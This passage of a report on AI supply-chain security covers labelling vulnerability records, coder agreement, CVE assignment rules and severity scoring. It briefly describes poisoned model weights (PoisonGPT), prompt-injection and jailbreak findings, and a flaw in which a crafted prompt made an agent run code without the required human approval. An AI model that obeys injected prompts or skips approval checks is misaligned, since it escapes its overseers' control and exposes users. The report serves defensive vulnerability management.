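In Case A, the component is the library, because the component is the part that somebody has to change. The cause is how the flaw got into that component, not how an attacker might use it later. Without these two rules, a coder might enter "model" and "tampering" because the danger arrives in a model file. The mistakes in PyTorch's code and in its documentation, which OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* cites, were both accidents. If someone published a malicious file that exploited the flaw, that file would need its own record, with "tampering" as the cause.

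A single record for Case B would list two causes and two remedies, and a reader could not tell which remedy went with which cause. The same problem arose in March 2026 with LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to many language models. According to OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), a compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed an access token, and two malicious LiteLLM releases followed. Trivy's users and LiteLLM's users had to take different steps, so they needed separate records.

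The effect of the Ultralytics releases is debatable. The cryptocurrency miner took processor time from its victims, which is a loss of availability, but an attacker who can run a miner can usually run other programs too. Recording observed and possible effects separately avoids having to choose between them. It also distinguishes this case from LiteLLM, which would otherwise have much the same labels. The LiteLLM malware collected private keys and other credentials, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). Confidentiality was therefore the main concern, and users had to replace every credential the malware could have read.

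"Withdrawal" is a better label than "patch" for the tampered releases, because the original software had no mistake for a new version to correct. A coder might enter "patch" because Ultralytics published a clean version afterwards. LiteLLM's maintainers did too, and their *Security Update* (2026) announces a clean release from a rebuilt publishing system. The reach of the Ultralytics releases is easier to establish. Nguyen and colleagues report that users of two other projects, ComfyUI and comic-translate, found the miner running in those applications.

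Huynh and Hardouin deliberately altered EleutherAI's model to make PoisonGPT, as a demonstration. "Tampering" is still the correct label because it describes the act, not the motive, but the record should add that this was a demonstration so that nobody counts it as a crime. The stage is the earliest point at which the problem existed. Here, that was when they edited the weights to add a false fact, before they uploaded the model under a misleading name. The reach is "unknown" because Hugging Face could count downloads but not the copies people made from them. Retraining was unnecessary because EleutherAI's original model was still available and sound.

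### How to test whether coders agree

To test a set of labels, two people code the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because two people who chose labels at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two people label the cause of 100 findings and agree on 80. Each labelled half the findings "accident" and half "tampering", so they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

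The same 80 agreements are much weaker evidence of consistent labeling if one label is rare. If both people used "accident" for 90 of the 100 findings and "tampering" for the other 10, chance agreement would be 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa about −0.11. They would not have agreed on any case of tampering.

The most relevant figures come from Wang and colleagues, who coded vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. Two of them independently labelled a tenth of the 597 vulnerabilities and reached a kappa of 0.65. After a session to clarify the guidelines and definitions, they labelled another tenth and reached 0.91, and by the end of the full labelling kappa was consistently above 0.8. Clearer rules probably explain much of the improvement, but the coders had also practised and discussed their disagreements. A third person with only the written guidelines might not agree with them as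 closely.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how organisations responded to AI incidents, giving each record up to five of 32 labels. Two people coded 300 records using the label names and some general instructions, but not the researchers' detailed boundary rules. They reached a kappa of 0.76 across all the labels, but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 records (27%). For one rare label, on conflicts of interest, they agreed on 97% of records, but kappa was only 0.17.

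A language model, GPT-5-mini, agreed with each of the two people more closely than the two people agreed with each other (0.84 and 0.88), so it could plausibly help classify a large archive. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since people and models can misclassify a record in the same way.

Other studies report high agreement on small samples. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the root causes of 31 service failures, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents they coded. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reached a kappa of 0.816 on 100 passages from companies' disclosure policies, not from vulnerability records. Nguyen and colleagues calculated no kappa, because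 one of them coded the data and another reviewed the list of categories. That is a reasonable way to develop categories, but it doesn't show whether someone outside the team would apply them the same way.

A kappa figure can also measure agreement between two rankings rather than between two coders. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.20 between the experts' ranking of risks and a ranking based on incidents.

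Each label in a seven-label record needs its own agreement test. If two people agree on each label 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), a study from outside security, calculates kappa for each of four labels and also counts the reviews on which all four matched. Coders should calculate these figures before they discuss their answers, because the figures would mean little once the disagreements had been settled. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did this for 150 of 1,331 incidents.

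### Common failures and how to correct them

Overlapping classes often cause disagreement. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists "tainted open-source models" under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain, so PoisonGPT fits both. Huwyler found a class for all 133 incidents in a test sample, but this doesn't show that two people would choose the same class for each incident.

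Each doubtful boundary between categories needs a written rule with an example, and someone should check the examples against the rules. Popchanovska and colleagues have a rule that puts a regulator's fine under legal enforcement, but their worked example of such a fine adds a financial label, so two coders could both follow the guide and still label such a fine differently.

A different problem arises when one label has to describe both cause and effect. *Evaluation Blindness* includes two incidents in which a model invented legal advice or citations. The cause belonged in the class for model errors and the effect in the class for legal liability. Both coders chose legal liability. Kappa cannot detect the problem because the coders agreed, but anyone who looked for invented citations under model errors would miss both incidents.

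Recording cause, technique and effect in separate fields solves the problem. It also avoids having to settle a dispute, described by Piao and colleagues, over whether AI vulnerabilities are special because of how they work or ordinary because they leak data like any others. Cisco's framework separates an attacker's objective from the technique but files each technique under one objective, even though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. Each field should therefore allow multiple values.

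An "other" class fills up when coders use it for anything difficult. A separate "unknown" class keeps out cases where the facts are missing, and requiring coders to explain each use of "other" in a sentence discourages casual use. When similar explanations accumulate, the maintainers can create a new class. Popchanovska and colleagues extended an older taxonomy in much the same way. They collected the responses that matched none of its entries, grouped them and named the groups. In the finished scheme, only 67 of 6,893 records (about 1%) had no label except "other".

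A class with a reasonable name can have the same fault if it is too broad. Huwyler's "misuse" class contains 81 of the 133 incidents (61%). Its definition ranges from prompt injection to deepfakes and staff use of unapproved tools, so the class needs to be subdivided before anyone can act on it.

New versions of a taxonomy can change what old records mean, as happened when OWASP reused the code LLM04 for a different risk. Every label should therefore include the name and release of its scheme and the date the label was assigned. With each new release, maintainers should retire old codes instead of reusing them, and publish a mapping from old classes to new ones. A program can apply the mapping if a class has only been renamed or merged with another.

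If a class has been split, somebody has to reread the old records. For example, the taxonomy that Popchanovska and colleagues extended had a class for incident response and recovery, which included emergency shutdowns. Their version has a separate class for disabling a system or feature. An old record coded "incident response and recovery" might belong in either class or both, and the code alone doesn't show which. If nobody has time to reread the record, it should keep its old label, marked with the old release of the taxonomy.

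The facts in a record can also change while the taxonomy stays the same. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), another record of the malicious LiteLLM releases, gained a third version, 1.107.0, in October 2026, seven months after the attack. Someone who coded the record in March could not have considered that release, which may belong to a separate attack. The coding date shows which labels need rechecking.

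## Deciding whether a finding gets a CVE identifier

A labelled finding still needs an identifier that other people can search for. For most software vulnerabilities this is a CVE identifier, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides whether to assign one. CNAs work from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules use "must" for an obligation, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a free choice, and several disputes about AI depend on which word applies.

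A CNA must decide whether a vulnerability exists, whether it is public or soon will be, which CNA has scope to handle it, and whether it is one vulnerability or several. The PyTorch, Ultralytics and PoisonGPT cases all predate version 4.2.0 of the rules, and the programme does not apply new rules to old assignments. Applying this version to these cases therefore shows how a CNA would handle the same findings today.

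### Is there a vulnerability?

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability includes the usual criterion of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

The second part helps to explain why the PyTorch flaw counts as a vulnerability. PyTorch's documentation had long warned that loading a stranger's model in the ordinary mode could run code inside it, and a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. But the documentation described the restricted mode as safe, so a file that ran commands in that mode broke a policy that programmers relied on. PyTorch's maintainers accepted that the flaw was a vulnerability, and CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its own product has one.

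Malicious code is harder to classify. Under rule 4.1.7, a CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A virus does what its author intended, so there is no mistake to correct, and if every virus qualified, CVE would become a catalogue of malware. If someone has modified a legitimate product to make it malicious, rule 4.1.8 lets the CNA choose whether to call that a vulnerability.

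An attack on PyTorch's users in December 2022 falls under the first of these rules. PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions released daily, needed a helper package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer pip fetched that one instead. The malicious package copied files and system details from the machines it reached. Because the attacker wrote it to be malicious, it could not get a CVE identifier under rule 4.1.7. Pip's handling of private and public sources is a separate question. An older record, CVE-2018-20225, covers it but is marked as disputed because the behaviour is intentional.

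In the Ultralytics case, the attacker altered a product already in use and published it under its real name, so rule 4.1.8 applies. A CNA could have assigned an identifier, but the formal advisory lists none. Red Hat did assign one, CVE-2024-3094, to the backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. Because similar attacks can differ in whether they receive an identifier, a missing one does not mean that the attack was minor.

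PoisonGPT gets no identifier because it was a research demonstration, and CNAs must not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities created deliberately for education or research. The example in the rules is WebGoat, an insecure website that OWASP publishes for teaching. The exclusion applies even though PoisonGPT might also seem to fall under rule 4.1.8, since Huynh and Hardouin modified a sound model. If a criminal had uploaded the same file, the exclusion would not apply, and a CNA would have to decide whether a false answer about the Moon landing harms integrity in the programme's sense.

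### Is it public, and does its being AI matter?

CVE is a catalogue of public vulnerabilities, so a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that reserves an identifier during an embargo must reject it if nobody ever publishes the vulnerability. A CNA also should not assign an identifier to a vulnerability in a product that was never publicly available. For example, a flaw in a stock-forecasting model that a retailer built for its own staff would normally stay out of the catalogue.

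The rules recommend disclosing a vulnerability and assigning it an identifier, whether or not a fix exists, if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier or CNA has to act or assess the risk.

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It can still refuse an identifier for a flaw in an AI system if the flaw has no effect on security, which is a common objection to reports about a model's behaviour.

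OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to those on its own servers. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, which people can report through a separate channel. The distinction between software and servers is practical because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But a server flaw might already have exposed the retailer's customer records, in which case the retailer would need to assess the damage. The rules recommend an identifier in that situation, so refusing to number any server flaws would be hard to defend, though the word "generally" in OpenAI's policy allows exceptions.

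### Who decides, and what happens after a refusal

Every CNA has an approved scope, such as "Supplier X's products only". The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, which the programme calls the right of first refusal. This CNA is often the supplier, because the supplier knows the product and having one decision-maker makes duplicates less likely. If a supplier CNA finds a vulnerability in a library it uses, and the library's supplier is also a CNA, it must notify that supplier and let it decide first. If the library's supplier is not a CNA, the CNA that found the vulnerability should try to notify it but is not required to.

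This means a company often judges reports about its own mistakes. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, raises the question of whether Flock, a maker of surveillance cameras and licence plate readers that recently became a CNA, can be trusted to do this. The main safeguard is that a refusal is not final. Each CNA answers to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, and the programme also has CNAs of last resort for cases that no other CNA covers or will take.

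There are three separate 72-hour limits:

- If a vulnerability is already public, the CNA with first refusal has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or does not answer, the Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability.
- If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
- A CNA that publicly discloses an identifier it assigned must publish the full record within 72 hours, and should do so within 24.

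A public vulnerability could therefore wait six days for an identifier, or longer if nobody tells the Root promptly. If a CNA has already announced that it won't assign one, as OpenAI has for most server flaws, the case can go to the Root without the first wait.

These limits on assignment don't apply while a vulnerability is private. If the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure. If the CNA agrees there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort. A finder that is itself a CNA can assign the identifier directly if its scope covers the vulnerability.

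Disputes also arise between CNAs. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, describe one in which the first CNA did not regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. This caused friction with the researcher and with a second CNA, which eventually published the record. A record that remains in dispute must have a "disputed" tag and an explanation. In October 2025 the Board discussed how to handle permanently disputed records (CVE Board, 2025). Some members suggested a panel to make a final decision, while others preferred to keep both accounts in the record and let users decide. Keeping both accounts suits AI findings better for now, because a panel would have few settled precedents to apply.

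If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a CVE identifier. The identifier at least lets people discuss the issue under one name.

### One identifier or several?

The main test for giving two flaws separate CVE identifiers is whether someone could fix one without fixing the other. The two flaws in PyTorch's restricted mode have separate identifiers because version 2.6.0 fixed the first, while the second remained until version 2.10.0. If a CNA can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently, it should assign only one identifier.

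Under rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they share code must have the same identifier. Debian and Red Hat therefore both use CVE-2025-32434 when they tell customers about their own copies of PyTorch. If a CNA doesn't know whether the products share code, it should assign separate identifiers.

If a product can be used safely, each other product that uses it in an unsafe way must get its own identifier. For example, vLLM originally loaded models without turning on PyTorch's restricted mode, and that vulnerability has its own identifier, CVE-2025-24357. The later problem was a fault in the restricted mode itself in older PyTorch versions, so it belongs to PyTorch. Under rule 4.1.11, updating a library is never a new vulnerability in the product that contains it. If vLLM's maintainers or the retailer issue an advisory telling people to move to PyTorch 2.6.0, they should cite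 PyTorch's identifier and not request another.

The table applies the rules to each finding.

| Finding | Is it a vulnerability? | Identifier under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| A: PyTorch loading flaw | Yes | One, shared by products that contain the code |
| B1: Ultralytics build flaw | Yes | One recommended if it could cause significant harm |
| B2: tampered Ultralytics releases | A CNA may decide that they are | Optional, and probably one for all four releases |
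| torchtriton | No, because it was malicious from the start | None |
| C: PoisonGPT | Excluded as a research demonstration | None |

The two Ultralytics findings need separate decisions because each needed its own fix. The build flaw also came back after its first fix. If a fix is incomplete, a CNA may assign a new identifier to the remaining vulnerability or keep the old one. The rules don't cover a complete fix that someone later undoes, so the CNA would have to use its judgement.

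### What identifies a malicious package

A malicious package without a CVE identifier can still have a public record. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, gives malicious packages identifiers that begin with "MAL", such as MAL-2026-2144, one of the records for the malicious LiteLLM releases. GitHub's advisories and the Python community's PYSEC entries can also cover malicious packages. Each record lists the package and its malicious versions, or every version if the whole package was malicious.

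Some security companies also use private identifiers. *Risks in AI Models*, part of Mend's product documentation, describes two series, one for malicious packages and another often used for new vulnerabilities that don't have a CVE identifier yet. These identifiers help Mend's customers but are of little use to anyone with a different scanner.

A retailer that checks its software only against CVE would miss both torchtriton and the tampered Ultralytics releases. It also needs a source such as OSV, and its staff need to know that updating, the usual response to a CVE record, is not enough after someone installs a malicious package.

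### Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

The CVE rules work well for the software around a model, but people disagree about how they apply to the model itself, meaning its weights file and the way it responds.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA's security staff, argues that CVE identifiers should nearly always go to the software that loads or uses a model. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight into a database query, an attacker can extract private data, but the fault is in the website because the database worked as designed. Similarly, if someone copies a model by sending it unlimited queries, the application should have limited them.

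When someone suggests a CVE identifier for a model, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be "no" in almost every case, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. The one possible exception it gives is deliberate poisoning during training, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in a particular file.

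The argument is convincing for PyTorch, where changing the library fixed the problem for every model file. It is also convincing for general complaints about jailbreaks, because a record stating that language models sometimes obey hostile instructions would give the retailer nothing to update.

NVIDIA's argument is weaker in two other places. First, NVIDIA paraphrases the CVE definition as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, and omits behaviour that violates a security policy. A model can behave exactly as its weights determine and still violate a policy its supplier announced. Second, NVIDIA treats tampered weights as a supply chain matter that CVE shouldn't track, but allows an exception for tampering through training data. Either way, a particular file is bad and users need to stop using it. Rule 4.1.8 covers modified products regardless of how they were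 modified.

In December 2024, a member of the CVE Board (2024) warned that outside organisations might define the scope of CVE for AI if the CVE programme did not. The programme's AI Working Group was drafting a position for the Board to review, according to the Board's minutes for 8 January 2025 (CVE Board, 2025). Two weeks later, the group reported on a survey that asked its members which AI cases they would give a CVE identifier. Even these specialists disagreed, and the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results".

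By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The draft said that most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board was still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The group does not appear to have published a final version. The August 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability and when to assign an identifier mention AI only in rule 4.2.3.

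*No CVE, no problem?*, a security company's blog post by Keller, reports second-hand an early conclusion that prompt injection that merely gets past a filter generally does not qualify for a CVE identifier, but can qualify if it leads to an ordinary security failure such as exposed personal data. This fits the existing rules, under which a CNA should not treat bypassing an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug.

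Two records from 2026 illustrate the distinction. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page reproduces CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt make an agent run code without the required human approval. Version 0.8.5 fixed this flaw, which was conventional even though an attacker could reach it through a prompt. CVE-2026-4399 is harder to classify. According to PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)*, an attacker could use prompts to bypass the restrictions on a chatbot called Millie. The bypass might expose restricted data, which would support assigning an identifier, but another CNA could reasonably have called it a jailbreak.

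### Whether AI needs a different system

Bieringer and colleagues go further than NVIDIA and expect reporting methods adapted from cybersecurity to fail for AI. Some of their reasons are much stronger objections to CVE identifiers than others.

Secrecy makes a report about an AI model harder to check, but it does not prevent the finding from getting a CVE identifier. A CNA needs reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and it does not have to let outsiders reproduce the attack. Bieringer and colleagues contrast confidential models with the publicly available software that CVE covers, whose vulnerable part people can share and inspect. However, CVE also covers much commercial software whose source code is secret.

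Many attacks on AI have no reliable defence. This is a serious problem for an embargo, which is supposed to give the supplier time to fix the vulnerability, but CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI incidents to be very frequent, since an attacker can alter inputs in hundreds of ways. But CNAs assign identifiers to vulnerabilities rather than incidents, so a hundred prompts that exploit the same mistake need only one identifier.

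Their point about attribution is harder to answer. A model's bad behaviour might come from polluted training data, reused weights or code, and it may be impossible to prove which. A CVE record can leave the cause open for a while and mark a product's status as "unknown". But someone has to choose which CNA gets the right of first refusal, which is hard when nobody knows whose component is at fault.

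They also point out that the same error can matter much more in one setting than in another. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. Ordinary software libraries have this problem too, but to a lesser degree, because people reuse general-purpose models for a wider range of tasks.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that a claim about a model has to be statistically valid. One malicious file was enough to prove the PyTorch flaw, but one bad answer from a chatbot proves much less. This is because the same question may get a good answer next time, and the CVE rules set no failure rate at which a behaviour becomes a vulnerability. The paper also notes that many reports of bias fall outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability.

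Bieringer and colleagues want reports to focus on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, since nearly all models are already known to have some. If a model is secret, the reporter could demonstrate the same mechanism on a public one. Companies could also pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, with an independent body overseeing reporting. These are sensible proposals for learning from attacks, but the retailer can't use them to check whether the file on its server is the bad one. It can do that with an identifier, so the new system would complement CVE more than replace it. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing new AI vulnerability standards into CVE, which would spare users from searching two unrelated catalogues.

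A reasonable test for a model is whether it is an identifiable version, has a security problem that sound versions lack, and requires action from its users. A criminal's copy of PoisonGPT could pass if the CNA accepted the planted falsehood as harm to integrity. A jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots would normally fail this test.

Even this test doesn't settle how to count copies of a model. Suppose an open model contains a backdoor and a thousand people have fine-tuned it. Further training might have removed the backdoor from some of their models, and it is unclear whether weights count as shared code under rule 4.2.13. An uncertain CNA would have to consider assigning a thousand identifiers. One identifier for the original model, with a list of known descendants, would be more useful, but the CVE programme would need to write a rule for it.

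### Letting AI companies number what their models find

AI models also find vulnerabilities in other people's software, and the CVE programme has designed a pilot for the companies that build the most capable models. The pilot concerns who may assign identifiers to these findings and does not affect whether a model itself can have an identifier. An AI company might therefore be a CNA for its own products and have a separate researcher role for everyone else's.

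In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA called for AI companies to be more closely integrated into the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Daniel Larson, also of CISA, said CNAs of last resort faced a growing problem because AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign an identifier. The rising volume of reports and the false ones among them add to the work.

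The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, after which the programme will review the results and may continue, change or end the pilot. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, and a human must validate each finding. Participants must also record the type of weakness, name the product by its repository or download, and give the affected versions as usefully as they can. They should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said that proposed fixes are unwelcome.

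Most of the remaining conditions protect the right of first refusal. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must not assign an identifier. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless its terms and conditions make this impossible. In every case, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can choose which CNA to use. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours, as long as no other CNA has done so.

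Three days is very little time for a volunteer maintainer who may be away or have a long queue of reports. The 72 hours are a minimum wait before publication, though, not a deadline for it. Participants must also notify maintainers before disclosure and minimise the time users are exposed without a fix. The rule's effect on maintainers will depend largely on whether companies publish as soon as it allows.

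The pilot is also stricter than the general rules. Participants must not assign an identifier if an attacker could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security, whereas other CNAs should assign one if they remain in doubt. This makes sense for a company whose model can produce findings faster than people can check them, but a human researcher and an AI company could report the same obscure flaw and get different decisions.

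## Rating severity and urgency

A company that follows public records will find far more flaws than it can fix at once. To prioritize them, it needs to know how bad exploitation would be, how likely it is, and what to do now. People often use one number for all three, although the answers can differ. GitHub scored the PyTorch flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Debian calls it a "Minor issue" in its bookworm release and has left the package there unpatched. The two ratings are compatible because GitHub rated the harm an attacker could do, while Debian decided whether the flaw deserved its own security update.

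### How bad: scoring the PyTorch flaw by hand

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS, which calculates a score from a set of multiple-choice answers called a vector. Most published scores are base scores. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, a base score reflects the characteristics of a vulnerability that don't change over time, and assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software.

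Version 3.1 is still in wide use, and its formula is short enough to work by hand. For a flaw with "unchanged scope", meaning that the damage stays within the faulty component's own security boundary, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if there is no impact)

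Each letter stands for the weight that CVSS gives to an answer.

| Question | Answer for the PyTorch flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | High for all three | 0.56 each |
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |

Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

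Only the last answer is doubtful, because a malicious model file does nothing until someone or something loads it. If loading the file counts as user interaction, the weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score falls to 8.8. This lowers the CVSS rating from "critical" (9.0 and above) to "high" (7.0 to 8.9).

Published ratings differ on this point and others. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) counts loading the file as active user interaction and rates the risk "high". Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* has a version 3.1 vector with high attack complexity and only a low loss of integrity, which gives a score of 3.7. That score is hard to defend, since an attacker who can run commands can also read and delete files. The entry's version 4.0 vector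 is identical to GitHub's. NVD has cut back on adding its own scores, so users have less help choosing between ratings like these.

The choice between 9.8 and 8.8 is closer. Nobody scoring a library such as PyTorch can know every way programmers will use it. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that scorers using version 3.1 should therefore assume the worst reasonable use and write down their assumptions where possible. A website that automatically loads models uploaded by strangers is a reasonable use and requires no action from employees, so "None" is a fair answer for the public record, although the CVE Program's record contains no such assumption. A retailer whose staff pick each model by hand could reasonably use 8.8 for its own purposes.

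### What CVSS 4.0 changes

GitHub's 9.3 comes from version 4.0 and is based on the same answers as the 9.8. The scores differ because version 4.0 doesn't use a short formula. FIRST sorted the possible vectors into groups, experts compared the groups, and a calculator adjusts the score within each group.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* divides its questions into four groups: base, threat, environmental and supplemental. The threat group covers whether exploits exist, and the environmental group lets users adjust the answers to fit their own systems. User interaction can now be "passive" or "active", and a new question covers conditions that must already hold on the target.

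Version 4.0 also replaces "scope" with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems that an attacker could reach through it. GitHub rated every effect on other systems as "none". If the retailer's chatbot could issue refunds, the retailer would have reason to change those ratings.

The decimal place in a CVSS score is not meaningful, so a gap between 9.3 and 9.8 is too small to decide which of two flaws to fix first. NIST (2022) evaluated the version 3 equations and found that they represent the opinion of the experts who maintain CVSS, because no ground truth about severity was available to test them against.

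### How likely: EPSS and the KEV catalogue

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that exploitation of a vulnerability will be observed in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* describes it as a daily estimate, so a score should be reported with its date. A machine-learning model produces the estimates from about 1,400 input signals, including published exploit code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center.

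Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in how EPSS compares with CVSS. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that a company that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all vulnerabilities, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. EPSS gave similar coverage by selecting 6% of the vulnerabilities, and 47% of those it selected were exploited. Out of 1,000 vulnerabilities, a company using EPSS would fix 60 instead of 507 and cover a similar number of exploited ones, about 28.

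EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVE records. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it reached 0.633 on the company's own measure, up from 0.514 for version 4. On that measure, a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1. Version 5 is clearly better than version 4 but still makes many wrong predictions.

Fluid Attacks lists an EPSS score of 0.432% for the PyTorch flaw, or about 1 chance in 230. GCVE listed nearly the same score on 6 June 2026, before EPSS version 5 replaced the model that produced it. The flaw would do great harm if someone exploited it, but the score means that anyone is unlikely to detect such an attack this month. EPSS is trained on detected attacks, and a poisoned model file opened on one researcher's laptop is probably harder to notice than an attack on thousands of public servers.

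CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists vulnerabilities that CISA has reliable evidence attackers have exploited. It does not predict exploitation. OpenCVE showed no KEV entry for the PyTorch flaw in May 2026. An entry is a strong reason to act quickly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of safety. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* recommends using EPSS and CVSS alongside records of known exploitation.

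EPSS and KEV both depend on CVE identifiers, so neither covers the tampered Ultralytics releases, which have none. The compromise of Trivy, which led to the malicious LiteLLM releases, has one, and Expel lists its EPSS score as 59.16%. A company that sorts its work by EPSS would find the Trivy attack near the top of its list, but the Ultralytics attack would be missing from it.

### How many AI-related vulnerabilities attackers exploit

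The best-known AI tools now have long lists of vulnerabilities. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security vendor TrendAI, counts 2,130 AI-related CVE records from 2025, up 34.6% in a year. Nearly half of those with severity scores were rated high or critical, which is about the same share as Empirical Security found for vulnerabilities of every kind.

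Far fewer show signs of exploitation. Expel tracked more than 1,250 AI-related CVE records across 50 vendors and found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of them, or roughly 50. Expel, which sells security services, counts demonstration code and EPSS scores as well as reported attacks, so some of these vulnerabilities may never have harmed anyone. Other attacks may have gone unreported. Expel also lists 82 records for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, in its summary table but 55 in the text. The 4.2% is a rough sign that exploitation is uncommon, but it can't serve as a rate of real attacks.

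Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, has six entries with exploit evidence, the most of the ten products Expel describes in detail. CISA added one of them to KEV on 25 March 2026. All six let an outsider run code or a workflow because Langflow didn't properly check who was making the request, an old kind of mistake in web software. Attackers seem to favour AI tools they can reach directly over a network. The PyTorch flaw is less convenient because the attacker has to get a file loaded.

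These figures may soon be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

### What to do now: SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a number. CERT/CC, which had already criticised CVSS, dates the first version of SSVC to 2019. The user answers a few questions, each with two to four possible answers, and a decision tree or table maps the answers to an action. Some of the questions are about the user's organisation, so two organisations can get different results for the same flaw.

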